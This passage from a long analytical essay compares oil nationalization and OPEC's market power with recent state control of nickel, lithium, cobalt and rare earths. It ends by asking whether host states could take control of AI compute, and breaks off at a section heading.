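Some of the effect attributed to the oil price may also come from the loss of American spare capacity, which happened at the same time. That loss both raised profits and made it harder for the companies to retaliate. Paltseva and her co-authors go further and treat expropriation as not feasible at all before the world oil order changed. Iran's experience in 1951 supports them, but Mexico expropriated its foreign oil companies in 1938 and kept the industry.

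Duncan's minerals allow a better test, because tin and copper do not boom in the same years as oil or each other. His model gives these chances of expropriation in one year, for a country halfway between dictatorship and democracy that has been independent for some time:

| | 1960s and 1970s | 1980 to 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| No price boom | 3.3% | Below 0.1% |
| Price boom | 22.1% | 0.6% |

Price booms raised the risk of expropriation both before and after 1980. But a country was more likely to expropriate in an ordinary year before 1980 than in a boom year afterward, so something other than price must have changed too.

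Part of that gap probably comes from which observations each study counts. Duncan's 2,408 observations are exactly 56 country-mineral pairs times 43 years, so he kept counting countries after they had taken over their mines and had little left to expropriate. Mahdavi avoids this by dropping a country once it has nationalized.

The 2000s give clearer evidence that prices matter. Oil prices rose sharply from 2003, and most of the new takeovers came in 2006 and 2007, too late to have started the rise. Venezuela pushed out ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips, and Russia made Shell sell half of its stake in the Sakhalin-2 field for $7.5 billion, well below its market value. Prices were back at their 1970s level, but far fewer countries took over oil assets. High prices seem to make a takeover tempting, but in the 1970s governments had also just learned from each other that they could get away with it.

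## What state ownership and OPEC changed

By 1980 state-owned companies produced and sold well over half the crude oil on world markets, according to *Nationalizing Oil in the 1970s*. Today they control about 90 percent of the world's oil and gas reserves and produce more than half of its oil and gas. Governments that took over their oil industries usually got more money. It is harder to say how well they ran the industry, or how much power OPEC gave them over the price.

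### Revenue

In his article for the Institute for Sustainable Energy Policy, Mahdavi finds that governments earn more when a state company runs production than under any other arrangement. He gives two reasons. A state company cannot leave if taxes get too high, as a private company can. A private company may also overstate its costs to reduce its taxable profit, and a government has more ways to get accurate figures from a company it owns.

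Suppose an oil field earns a true profit of $100 million a year. A private operator reports only $90 million of it and pays 65 percent of that in tax, or $58.5 million. A state company runs the field less well and earns only $85 million, but the government can take all of it. Now suppose the state company also invests too little, so its profit shrinks by 4 percent a year, while the private operator's would have stayed level. In the eleventh year the government gets $56.5 million, less than the private operator would have paid in tax. But over the first ten years it has collected about $127 million more than the tax would have raised. This invented example shows why a leader might accept a decline that mostly hurts his successors.

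Comparing countries may exaggerate the benefit of state production. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, where state companies run the fields, also have some of the world's cheapest oil to produce and would earn a lot under almost any arrangement. *Power Grab* (Mahdavi, 2020) addresses this problem for Iran by using BP's revenue projections to estimate what the government would have earned in 1974 and 1975 if the shah had not put the national company in charge. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the projections account for the price jump of 1973–74, which raised every exporter's revenue regardless of who ran the fields.

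In at least 25 countries, the national oil company collects more than a fifth of all government revenue. A badly run company can therefore quickly become a problem for the whole budget.

### Efficiency

Mahdavi accepts other researchers' findings that state-run oil companies become less efficient and extract less oil over time, because they face little competition and have little reason to try new techniques. Much of the numerical evidence on state ownership comes from studies that compared companies in other industries before and after privatization. Chang and colleagues review several of these studies.

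| What the study covered | What happened after privatization |
|---|---|
| Brazilian iron ore industry | Productivity, which had barely grown before, rose significantly |
| Former state companies in Mexico, in various industries | Output rose by more than 50% and operating profits by 24% |
| 230 companies in 32 developing countries | Profits, efficiency, investment and output all rose significantly |

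The Mexican study attributed 64 percent of the improvement in profits to productivity gains from better incentives. But governments often change other economic policies while they privatize, and the study of 230 companies found that those changes strongly affected the results. In Brazil, iron ore companies that had always been private improved too. The researchers suggest that state companies had weakened competition for everyone, though anything else that helped the whole industry at the time would have produced the same pattern.

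These results are hard to apply to oil because an oil company's output depends so much on its geology. State oil companies also have duties that private ones don't. "A national oil company's first objective is not profit," Mahdavi told UC Santa Barbara. Governments may expect the company to create skilled jobs or sell fuel cheaply at home, both of which make it look inefficient.

Suppose two companies each produce 1,000 barrels a day from identical wells. The private one has 10 workers and sells all its oil at $70 a barrel, so its daily revenue is $7,000 per worker. The state company has 15 workers and sells a fifth of its oil at home for $20 a barrel and the rest at $70. Its daily revenue is $4,000 per worker, 43 percent less, even though it produces the same amount of oil.

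The extra jobs and cheap fuel may be a poor use of the money, but that is a different failure from letting the wells decay, as Venezuela's state company, PDVSA, did. World Oil's *Venezuela issues sweeping oil regulations to expand private sector role* (2026) describes how a once thriving company deteriorated through years of mismanagement and corruption. State ownership probably makes oil companies less efficient on average, but a simple comparison of revenue per worker would overstate the difference.

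### What a national oil company actually does

Many countries have a national oil company, but some of these companies produce hardly any oil. Mahdavi distinguishes four arrangements:

| Examples | What the state company does | What foreign companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, Kuwait | Runs all operations | Perform specific tasks for a fee |
| Angola, Kazakhstan | Takes part in production but runs only a minority of the fields | Run most of the fields |
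| Nigeria, Brunei | Oversees the producers, much like a regulator | Run production |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Collects taxes and royalties | Run production |

Saudi Arabia and Congo have both nationalized their oil, but the Saudi government has more control over its industry. It can order its own company to pump less, and it can see what each well costs. The Congolese government, which nationalized its oil in 1999, depends on private operators for both the oil and the information about it, as Iran did in the 1920s when it could not check Anglo-Persian's accounts.

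Mahdavi's evidence of higher revenue applies only to state companies that run production. A government that creates a company only to hold shares or collect taxes does not learn as much about costs, and its private operators can still leave.

Some newer producers want a share of the oil without running the fields. Kenya and Ghana have used "back-in participation", in which private companies pay for exploration and bear the loss if they find nothing. If they find oil, the state can buy into the field by repaying part of their costs in exchange for a share of the output. Mahdavi calls this a form of indirect expropriation and says it is unclear whether international courts would accept it. He also suggests that governments place officials in the companies' technical meetings, which would help with the information problem at little cost.

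### Does OPEC hold back oil?

OPEC did not assign production quotas to its members until 1982. The political scientist Jeff Colgan thinks these quotas have made little difference. In *Does OPEC Matter?*, an exchange with Levi, he argues that there is no good evidence that OPEC is a cartel, based on four tests of whether it restricts its members' output.

| What a cartel's members should do | What Colgan found |
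|---|---|
| Increase output more slowly after joining | Output grew at almost the same rate in the five years before and after joining |
| Keep to their quotas | Total output was above the quotas 96% of the time from 1982 to 2009 |
| Change output when quotas change | Quota changes explained at most 1.8% of the monthly changes in output |
| Use up their reserves more slowly than similar countries outside the group | No significant difference |

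OPEC's nine main members exceeded their quotas by an average of 10 percent, or 1.8 million barrels a day. The quotas may still have reduced output. For example, a country that could produce 2.6 million barrels a day might produce 2.2 million under a quota of 2 million, exceeding its quota but still holding back 400,000 barrels a day.

Colgan therefore puts the most weight on the last test, which covers 42 countries over thirty years. OPEC members extract a smaller fraction of their reserves each year than other producers, but the difference largely disappears once he allows for other influences, such as the risk to investors and reserves per person. A country with a lot of oil per person can cover its spending without pumping as fast as possible, whether or not it belongs to OPEC.

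He thinks countries stay in OPEC largely for the prestige. Other governments believe OPEC controls the oil price, and its members host more foreign ambassadors than similar countries do.

Saudi Arabia is a partial exception. Colgan writes for Good Authority that the country can probably influence the oil price because it has spare capacity to turn on and off, but that it would have this power even without OPEC. A calculation shows why a large producer might cut output alone when a smaller one would not. Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel, and a cut of 1 million barrels a day by any country raises the price to $80. The output figures below are roughly those of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2025.

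| | Large producer, 9.3 million barrels a day | Smaller producer, 3.4 million barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| Daily revenue if nobody cuts | $651 million | $238 million |
| Daily revenue if it makes the cut itself | $664 million | $192 million |
| Daily revenue if the other one makes the cut | $744 million | $272 million |

The large producer gains a little by cutting output, while the smaller one loses heavily by doing so. Each would prefer that the other cut. A working cartel would get the smaller producer to cut too, so the important question is whether any producer besides Saudi Arabia holds back oil because of OPEC.

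Michael Levi, an energy specialist, called Colgan's paper impressive but criticized it in a review for the Council on Foreign Relations. One weakness is that the tests are more informative about the typical OPEC member than about the largest ones. Saudi Arabia produces a third of OPEC's oil. If OPEC helped it persuade one or two neighbors to join a production cut, the effect on the price could be large even if most members ignored their quotas.

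The UAE seems to have been such a neighbor. In 2025 it produced only 3.4 million of the 4.2 million barrels a day it could have produced, according to *UAE's exit from OPEC+ reduced the group's share of crude oil production* (2026) from the EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency. That left 19 percent of its capacity unused, about the same as Saudi Arabia's 20 percent. When the UAE announced its departure, Michigan Public (2026) reported that the country had long been frustrated with its quota, which suggests that the quota was limiting its production.

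The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with Colgan that OPEC is more of a political club than a cartel. It points out that Saudi, Kuwaiti and Emirati output has varied about as much as American output over the past three decades. But this is weak evidence, because a country that always produced a fifth below capacity would have steady output and still keep oil off the market.

Colgan's case is strong for most members up to 2010, when his data end. Since then, a few Gulf producers do appear to have held back oil under joint agreements. In 2016, after growing American shale oil production had helped push down prices, OPEC began to coordinate with Russia and other non-members in a group known as OPEC+. Saudi Arabia and the UAE made some of the largest voluntary cuts in the rounds that began in 2023.

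### OPEC in late 2026

The UAE left OPEC on May 1, 2026. Angola had quit in 2024 after a dispute over its quota. Khaleej Times' *What is Opec and what does UAE's exit from it mean?* lists eleven remaining members: Algeria, the Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Gabon, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Libya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela.

OPEC produced 35 percent of the world's crude oil in 2025, a share that would have been 31 percent without the UAE. The loss of the UAE's spare capacity may matter more, because few other members have much. The consulting firm Rystad Energy, cited by New Energy World, considers the UAE one of the main contributors to OPEC's ability to manage the market.

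The war in Iran that began on February 28 has delayed some of the effects. It effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and producers could not use a higher quota without a way to ship the oil. Of OPEC's members in the region, only Saudi Arabia and the UAE could send exports around the strait by pipeline. Iran had faced a similar problem in 1951, when it had plenty of oil but no tankers.

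Iraq, OPEC's second-largest producer, could be the next to leave. An OPEC review that will help set 2027 quotas provisionally put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq considers this too low and wants a quota of 5.9 million. Gulf Times' *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash* (2026) cited three people with knowledge of the matter, who said on November 30 that Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving. One of them, a senior Iraqi energy official, said Saudi Arabia had rejected Iraq's request for a higher quota.

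Iraq's oil ministry denied the same day that the country intended to suspend its OPEC membership. It called its position on the review "purely technical", according to Ya Libnan's *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters* (2026). The ministry also rejected reports of a dispute with Saudi Arabia, according to Lee's *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (2026). The claim that Iraq was considering suspension and the ministry's denial could both be partly true, since officials can discuss leaving to get a better quota and then deny it once the threat becomes public.

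The United States has urged Iraq and Venezuela to leave OPEC and barred Venezuela from paying its dues, according to UNN's *США закликали Венесуелу та Ірак вийти з ОПЕК*. Iraq says no country has pressured it. Venezuela would gain little oil by leaving, because recent production agreements exempt it from limits. Bakr (2026) argues in *Leaving OPEC won't give Venezuela its oil back* that it would also lose political leverage. This fits Colgan's view that membership is valuable mainly for political reasons.

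### How the majors survived

The majors lost most of their cheap oil in the 1970s but kept their refineries, customers and engineers. They could still earn money by refining and selling crude bought from the new state companies. They also had oil in places where the host government was less likely to take it, including Alaska and the British and Norwegian parts of the North Sea.

The higher prices helped to pay for this. When oil sold for $2 or $3 a barrel, nobody would have developed a difficult offshore field where production cost $6 a barrel, but at $11 such a field made a good profit. By pushing up the price of their own oil, the producing governments made their former concession holders' more expensive fields worth developing.

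The companies could also offer technology. Patrick Pouyanne, the head of the French company Total, which grew out of CFP, argued in GlobalCapital's *The worrying wealth of nations* that specialist contractors can supply individual techniques, but the big oil companies are better at combining them to manage a field over many years. He had an interest in saying so, and he conceded that the leading national companies have this skill too. But his argument is consistent with Mahdavi's example of Angola, which has a state company and still leaves most of its fields to firms such as ExxonMobil, Shell and Chevron.

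Where the state runs the whole oil industry, as in Saudi Arabia, foreign companies can still work under service contracts for a flat fee. They don't gain from price booms, but they have little for the government to seize.

Private companies have only about a tenth of the world's reserves but a much larger share of its output. These figures make the division between state and private control look clearer than it is, because a state may control reserves that a foreign company develops and operates.

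### Venezuela's return to concessions

Venezuela has reopened its industry to foreign companies on terms that in some ways resemble the old concessions. PDVSA had been giving up managerial control of production to Chevron and other private companies since 2022. On January 3, 2026, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro, and on January 29 the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, announced a reform of the oil law, according to Xinhua's *Venezuela announces oil deal with U.S* (2026). New regulations in July, which do not mention PDVSA, opened refining and fuel distribution to private companies as well.

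In August Venezuela granted a private company, North American Blue Energy Partners, 100-year concessions for 17 fields with about 65 billion barrels of reserves. D'Arcy's concession in Iran was for only sixty years. Xinhua's *U.S. releases details of its oil deal with Venezuela* (2026) lists what the company gave the American government in return:

- 35 percent of the shares in its parent company
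- a veto over any appointment to the board
- the right to buy 20 percent of the oil at the cost of production
- the first right to buy the other 80 percent

Here the United States is the home state and Venezuela is the host state. The American government has taken a smaller stake than Britain took in Anglo-Persian in 1914, but it has clearer rights to the oil.

Venezuela receives a royalty of at least 16 percent and an income tax of 34 percent, as Padilla (2026), in *Conoce los términos clave del acuerdo petrolero*, reports. An example with invented prices gives an idea of how the money might be divided. Suppose oil sells for $80 a barrel and costs $20 to produce. Out of every five barrels, the company sells four at the market price and one to the American government for $20. The total rent is $300. If Venezuela charges the royalty on the market value of all five barrels, and the company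 can deduct it before paying income tax on what it actually received, the rent is divided like this:

| Who receives it | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, in royalty and tax | $124 | 41% |
| American government, from buying oil at cost | $60 | 20% |
| American government, as owner of 35% of the company | $41 | 14% |
| The company's other owners | $75 | 25% |

In this example, Venezuela gets less than it would under the equal split it introduced in the 1940s. Its share would be 48 percent without the sale at cost. Francisco Ameliach, a Venezuelan legislator, defends the terms by pointing out that the last big project to develop new fields, thirty years ago, paid a royalty of only 1 percent. The government expects more than $100 billion of investment and $209 billion in taxes.

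Venezuela has kept legal title to its oil but given up much of its control over production and revenue. Rodríguez told the National Assembly in early December that the state still owns its oil and gas deposits. But the US Treasury manages the account that receives the oil money, which has taken in more than $12 billion since January, according to CNN Chile's *Venezuela asegura que se han suscrito acuerdos petroleros con 44 empresas*.

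Other companies are returning more cautiously. ExxonMobil, which Venezuela pushed out in 2007, signed a non-binding memorandum with PDVSA on November 9 (Mendoza, 2026, *Exxon Signs Preliminary Venezuela Oil Pact*). Later that month, Venezuela had signed 84 oil and gas agreements but was still producing only about 1.2 million barrels a day (Santos, 2026, *Venezuela Says It Has Signed 84 Oil Deals*). Rodríguez hopes to raise output to 2 million by 2030 and almost 3 million by 2036.

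## State control of minerals since 2020

Since 2020, several governments have gained control over the minerals used in batteries, chips and data centers, mainly by deciding what companies could mine or export, regardless of who owned the mines and refineries. Mexico and Chile relied more on state ownership to control their lithium. Venezuela, by contrast, still owns its oil but has given up much of its control over it.

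| Country | Mineral | Main instrument | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Nickel | Ban on ore exports since 2020, plus mining quotas | Lower quota planned for 2027 |
| Mexico | Lithium | State monopoly since 2022 | No production |
| Chile | Lithium | Joint venture between a state and a private company since 2025 | More output and private investment planned |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | Cobalt | Export bans and quotas since 2025 | All exports suspended |
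| China | Rare earths | Export licenses since April 2025 | Seven elements need licenses, and wider controls are on hold |

### Nickel in Indonesia

Nickel goes into stainless steel and many electric car batteries. In January 2020 Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore, so foreign companies that wanted the metal had to smelt the ore there. Chinese companies built most of the new smelters, and Indonesia now mines more than half of the world's nickel. The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which ruled against the ban in 2022. Indonesia appealed, but the WTO's appeals body had too few judges to hear the case, and the ban remained in force.

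The smelters gave the government a second source of power, much as Vernon's obsolescing bargain would predict. Their owners cannot move them, and the government sets the mines' ore production quota each year. To support prices, the mining ministry refused a general increase in the quota in July 2026, according to Antara News' *Indonesia limits nickel quota expansion to support global prices* (2026). Nickel still fell to $15,510 a ton on October 2, its lowest price of the year to that point. The government was by then considering a halt to new smelters, according to Juwita's *Indonesia mulls nickel smelter moratorium as global supply swells* (2026).

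It is unclear how tight the 2026 quota was. In August the Indonesian miners' association put it at 260 to 270 million tons, down from 379 million in 2025, according to Mining Weekly's *Indonesian nickel miner group says 2026 production quota additions to be granted* (2026). On December 1 the association said the government had approved 372 million tons for 2026, but that the mines had produced no more than 230 million by the end of October, according to 东方财富网's *APNI：2026年印尼镍矿获批配额高达3.72亿湿吨 2027年RKAB或进一步收紧* (2026). At that pace, they would produce about 276 million tons in the full year, nearly 100 million below the higher quota figure. If that figure is right, the quota did little to limit the country's total output.

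The ministry plans a nickel ore quota of 225 to 250 million tons for 2027, according to Shangbao Indonesia's *印尼拟将2027年镍矿石产量配额 降至2.25亿—2.5亿吨* (2026). That would be 9 to 18 percent below the 2026 pace, so the quota would probably hold output down. The smelters' association warns that some expensive new plants could open with no ore to process, according to 东方财富网's *FINI：2027年RKAB配额仍未明确 HPAL新项目或面临投产无矿* (2026). Smelters can import some ore, but the miners' association expected imports of only 22 to 25 million tons in 2026.

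Indonesia's policy attracted a nickel industry but has been less successful at keeping the price of nickel up, partly because so many smelters came. Carmakers can also use lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no nickel or cobalt.

### Lithium in Mexico and Chile

Mexico reserved its lithium for the state in April 2022 and created a state company, LitioMx, that August. LitioMx has not extracted any lithium. A geologist told López (2026, *Pierde México 4 años con litio*) that in three years the company received 36 million pesos (about $2 million), all for administration. The government's proposed 2027 budget again has no money for exploration or mining (Gante, 2026, *LitioMX enfrentará otro año sin dinero para desarrollar el litio mexicano*).

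Mexico has a technical problem as well as a financial one. Its known lithium lies in clay, and the head of an electric vehicle association told López that no viable technology can yet extract battery-grade lithium from clay. Nobody in Mexico was selling lithium when the government nationalized it, so buyers had no lost supply to replace. The government also canceled the concessions of Ganfeng, a Chinese company, which took the dispute to international arbitration. Castillo Vázquez (2026) reports in *Enfrenta México por litio otro arbitraje internacional* that Mexico faced another arbitration case over lithium by July 2026.

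In Chile, a private company, SQM, was already producing lithium from the Atacama salt flat under a state lease that ran until 2030. In December 2025, SQM and Codelco, the state copper company, merged their lithium subsidiaries into NovaAndino Litio, a joint venture that will operate until 2060 (Codelco, 2025). The Atacama site was due to supply 12 percent of the world's mined lithium in 2026, according to Benchmark's *SQM’s Atacama lithium operation secured to 2060 with Codelco partnership approval*.

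Codelco and SQM each own half of the venture. Argus Media reports that SQM runs it until the end of 2030, when control passes to Codelco through a "golden share" with special voting rights. Until then the state receives up to 70 percent of the operating margin on new production, and from 2031 it receives up to 85 percent of the margin, according to *Codelco, SQM kick off lithium tie-up with board meeting*. Both figures include taxes and lease payments.

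SQM had good reason to accept these terms because it could have lost the whole site when its lease ended. Codelco needed SQM's staff and expertise. Venezuela and its oil companies had settled early in the 1970s for similar reasons. In exchange for giving up control later, SQM got permission to extract another 300,000 tons by the end of 2030.

Chile's mining minister said in September that the new government wants private companies to lead investment in lithium but also plans to continue Codelco's partnerships (Ferrada, 2026, *Biministro Mas sobre Codelco en ChileDay Londres*). 东方财富网 reported in October that the minister aims to raise the country's output from about 300,000 tons a year to 700,000 within five to ten years. Planned investment in Chilean lithium has risen from $4.7 billion to $10.8 billion, according to CNN Chile's *La mayor en 13 años* (2026). Some of this is for NovaAndino's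 project, but the American company Albemarle is also planning a large one, so the state's bigger role has not deterred private investors.

Neither country has used lithium to pressure buyers. Chile could try, but Australia, Argentina and China also produce lithium, and withholding it would reduce the revenue Chile set up the venture to collect.

### Cobalt in the DRC

The DRC used to supply about three-quarters of the world's mined cobalt, a battery metal that its mines produce mostly as a by-product of copper. The government stopped all cobalt exports in February 2025 because of a glut, and replaced the ban with quotas eight months later. It capped exports at 96,600 tons a year, according to *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper* (Ncube, 2026).

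The price of cobalt hydroxide, the country's main cobalt export, more than quadrupled. It then fell by almost half from its peak in April 2026, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026). The regulator blamed weak demand, growing stocks and speculation, and suspended exports again on November 30. The suspension has no end date (Voltgrid News, 2026, *Congo Cobalt Export Suspension Starts Nov. 30; AP Cites 75% of Supply*), but the regulator plans to review it after four months.

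The DRC exported 61,441 tons of cobalt in the first nine months of 2026, compared with more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024. It therefore needed a price about 2.4 times as high to earn the same amount.

| Price compared with the level before the ban | Export revenue compared with before |
|---|---|
| The same | 58% lower |
| 2 times as high | 15% lower |
| 2.4 times as high | About the same |
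| 4 times as high | 70% higher |

The policy paid off well when the cobalt price was near its peak, but by November the price had probably fallen back to about twice its old level. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the price also changed during 2024 and the companies can still sell their stored cobalt. Those stocks are also a problem because mines that want to keep producing copper also produce cobalt, and buyers know that it will reach the market eventually.

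The government has used the quotas to gain control over the trade as well as the price. It took back export rights that companies had not used by June 30 and gave them to a state-controlled entity, according to Mining Weekly's *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026). The deadline encouraged a rush of shipments. June accounted for almost half of the second quarter's exports, and SMM predicted in *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026) that the extra cobalt would increase Chinese buyers' bargaining power when it arrived two or three months later. The rule may therefore have helped to push the price down.

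The companies with the largest quotas are CMOC of China, Glencore of Switzerland and Eurasian Resources Group. Ncube writes that miners have responded to the quotas by shifting toward copper and Western buyers. The DRC's cobalt customers can recycle old batteries or buy from Indonesia, the second-largest producer, where some of the new nickel plants that the country's ore policy helped to create also recover cobalt.

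In June Congo's government also banned exports of copper and cobalt concentrates, to make companies process more ore in the country (Mining Weekly, 2026, *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says*). But most cobalt hydroxide, which is already partly processed, still goes to China for refining.

### Rare earths in China

Rare earths are 17 metals. Some, including dysprosium and terbium, go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025 China began requiring a license for each export of seven rare earths. In October it announced controls on five more and, for the first time, on goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long used similar rules for chips (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

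China suspended the October controls for a year after trade talks with the United States. On November 9, 2026, it extended the suspension, but only until January 10, 2027. The April licenses remain in force. Chip makers use gallium and germanium. China has also suspended until January 27 a ban on selling these two metals and antimony to the United States, though exports for American military use remain illegal, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

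In *Pax Silica*, Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts argue that the controls forced the United States to compromise on tariffs. They quote US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the October measures "pointed a bazooka" at the free world's supply chains and industry. The timing supports their argument, although China also made a concession by suspending the controls.

Export licenses give a government more precise control than a cut in output. China's are also harder to get around than the Arab oil embargo of 1973, because China can ask who will use a shipment before approving it, and buyers have few other refiners to turn to.

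### Why refining matters more than ore

In 2024 China mined 69 percent of the world's rare earths, and it refines 85 to 90 percent. Other countries mined the remaining 31 percent but can refine only 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply, so between half and two-thirds of their ore has to go to China or wait for a new refinery. A new mine in Australia would not help a magnet maker in Japan if nobody outside China could process the ore.

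China has little cobalt ore, but it does roughly 55 to 65 percent of the world's lithium and cobalt refining, according to Byrappa and colleagues. The DRC had a larger share of cobalt mining than China has of rare earth mining, yet it has struggled to keep the cobalt price up for more than a few months.

Besides refining, the two countries differ in their dependence on mineral exports and in their aims. The Congolese government depends heavily on mining revenue, while rare earths are a tiny part of China's exports. China therefore loses little revenue if it stops selling them, but the buyers may have to stop making cars. China also wanted trade concessions, which it could get with a brief cutoff, while the DRC wanted a permanently higher price.

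Processing also gives a state little power if it is easy to replace or in oversupply. Indonesia has plenty of smelters, and its officials worry about a glut. China's position is stronger because rare earths are hard to separate from one another and China spent six decades building its industry. Tankers were a similar bottleneck for Iran in 1951.

### The American response

The United States has bought shares in mining companies, which it rarely did before 2025. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, which runs the country's only large rare earth mine, in California. The deal would give the government about 15 percent of the company. The department also guaranteed MP a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years. If the market price is $70, the government pays the company the other $40. Later that year the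 government took smaller stakes in Lithium Americas, which is developing a mine in Nevada, and Trilogy Metals, which is exploring for copper in Alaska.

The deal with MP resembles Britain's purchase of Anglo-Persian shares in 1914 more than Ickes's failed bid for Aramco in 1943, because MP, like Anglo-Persian, needed capital and a reliable customer. The price guarantee probably matters more than the shares, because Chinese refiners can sell cheaply enough to bankrupt a new competitor, and the Defense Department's 15 percent stake would then be of little use. Unlike Britain in 1914, the United States is both the home state and the host state, so no foreign government can take the mine.

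The government is also setting up a $12 billion reserve of critical minerals called Project Vault, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Weaponisation of Supply Chains*. A reserve can protect a buyer from a supply cutoff, as spare capacity protected the oil companies in 1967. If a country gets 80 percent of a metal from China and has stored a year's supply, the stock would cover the shortfall for 15 months if China stopped all shipments. That is enough time for a trade dispute but may not be enough to plan and build a refinery.

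In December 2025 the United States and several allies issued the Pax Silica declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. The declaration does not name China. Byrappa and colleagues give different counts of the members, but all their lists include Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Byrappa and colleagues expect Qatar and the Emirates to contribute money. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which are essential for making advanced chips, took part without signing. Nobody has officially explained what difference signing makes.

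The signatories are strong in chip design, memory chips and specialty chemicals, while China leads in mining, refining and assembly. Byrappa and colleagues conclude that the alliance must dominate every step of the supply chain to be secure. This seems too demanding. Iraq needed only a few willing buyers to survive a boycott in 1972, and a country that can refine a third of the metal it needs and has stored more is much harder to threaten than one that refines none. But they are right that a declaration alone will not get refineries built. Investors need to believe the governments will still support them when Chinese metal is cheap again.

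### How control weakens

Duncan found that governments seized more from mining companies during price booms. Indonesia and the DRC tightened their limits when prices were low, because they wanted to raise the price rather than collect a windfall. This strategy makes their control fragile. A higher price pays for new mines and recycling elsewhere, much as OPEC's prices paid for North Sea oil development, and if the price doesn't rise, the government loses sales without gaining anything in return.

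Buyers can also switch to products that do not use lithium. Sodium batteries are a much cheaper way to store power for electric grids and data centers, according to López, although they are too heavy and bulky for long-range electric cars. A lithium producer could permanently lose some customers even if no new lithium mine opens.

Smuggling is another weakness of export controls. A container of refined dysprosium is much easier to relabel or send through a third country than a tanker of crude oil. Even in China, official output figures leave out undocumented mining. The suspended October rules would have made rerouting harder by also covering foreign products, but to enforce them China would have had to trace its metals through factories in other countries.

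China may gain from suspending its controls a few months at a time. Buyers know China could cut them off, which helps it in trade talks. But while they can get Chinese metal at a low price, they have less reason to pay for a refinery elsewhere.

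## Whether host states could take control of compute

China can restrict exports of its rare earths because foreign buyers have few other refiners. A government that took over the AI data centers on its territory would usually depend on other countries too, because it would need a steady supply of chips designed and made abroad. By contrast, the producing states that took over oil wells in the 1970s already had the oil in their own territory.

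### Two published comparisons

*Digital oil* (Russell and McGravey, 2025) argues that oil is a better comparison for AI than nuclear technology, because private companies dominate both the oil and AI industries, states compete over both, and both depend on vulnerable supply chains. Writers on AI policy often make the nuclear comparison, but the oil one seems better for questions of trade and ownership. Governments built the first nuclear weapons in secret programs, while companies sell oil and AI chips to anyone who can pay, unless a government stops them. The paper is mainly about how the United States can secure its access to chips, so it takes a home state's perspective.

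In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) study the sale of "sovereign AI" from the host country's side. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, uses the term for a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. They find that Nvidia's publicity resembles Aramco's in Saudi Arabia in the 20th century. Both companies wanted access to their host countries' land and resources, and described themselves as partners in modernizing those countries.

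The comparison between cloud companies' "sovereignty controls" and Anglo-Persian's royalty formulas is more useful for judging who has control. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, offer governments encryption and promise to keep data inside the country. Like the royalty formulas, these measures can meet a political demand while leaving the company in charge. The provider can still cut off a customer, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit in 2025.

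Yew and her co-authors accept that the comparison is imperfect. Oil companies came to extract a resource from the host's land, while AI companies come to sell a product and can build a data center in almost any country. They reply that AI companies may be extracting resources too, such as electricity and data. That may be true, but the difference matters a great deal for a takeover. Iran still had its oil after Anglo-Iranian left, whereas a country that loses its chip supplier does not get the next generation of chips. Their evidence also comes largely from company publicity, so it is better evidence of how companies describe control than of how much control any government has.

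### How compute differs from oil

| | Oil | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where geology put it | Wherever a company can get power, land and permission to build |
| Lifespan | A large field can produce for decades | The building lasts for decades, but the chips fall behind within a few years |
| Substitutes | Other producers' oil and, for some uses, coal or gas | Another data center can do the same work, but few companies make advanced chips |
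| What a host needs from abroad | Buyers, tankers and some expertise | New chips, spare parts and software |
| Concentration | OPEC produced 35% of the world's crude in 2025 | The United States has about 72% of AI compute, and Taiwan makes over 90% of advanced chips |

A state that seized a data center could deliver computing power to customers over the internet. It would avoid the problem Iran faced in 1951, when would-be buyers of its nationalized oil could not find tankers. But customers could also easily replace the seized data center by moving their work to one in another country.

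Suppliers of advanced chips are much harder to replace than buyers of oil. After Europe stopped buying most Russian oil, Russia found other buyers in India, Turkey and China, according to Modern Diplomacy. A government that cannot buy advanced chips from American companies has few other sellers to approach. Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and two other American companies, Google and Amazon, designed much of the rest, Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

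In the personal essay *The Compute Bloc*, Gretzinger argues that compute is more concentrated than oil ever was and will stay that way, because a leading chip factory takes a decade and a great deal of money to build. Whether compute is more concentrated depends on what one counts. Taiwan's share of advanced chips is over 90 percent, but the oil majors' share of production outside the United States was almost as high in the mid-1950s, and they lost most of it within 25 years. The claim that compute will stay concentrated is more convincing. The majors lost control because their oil fields were in other countries, whereas most countries that host data centers have no advanced chip factories to take over.

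### The possible host states

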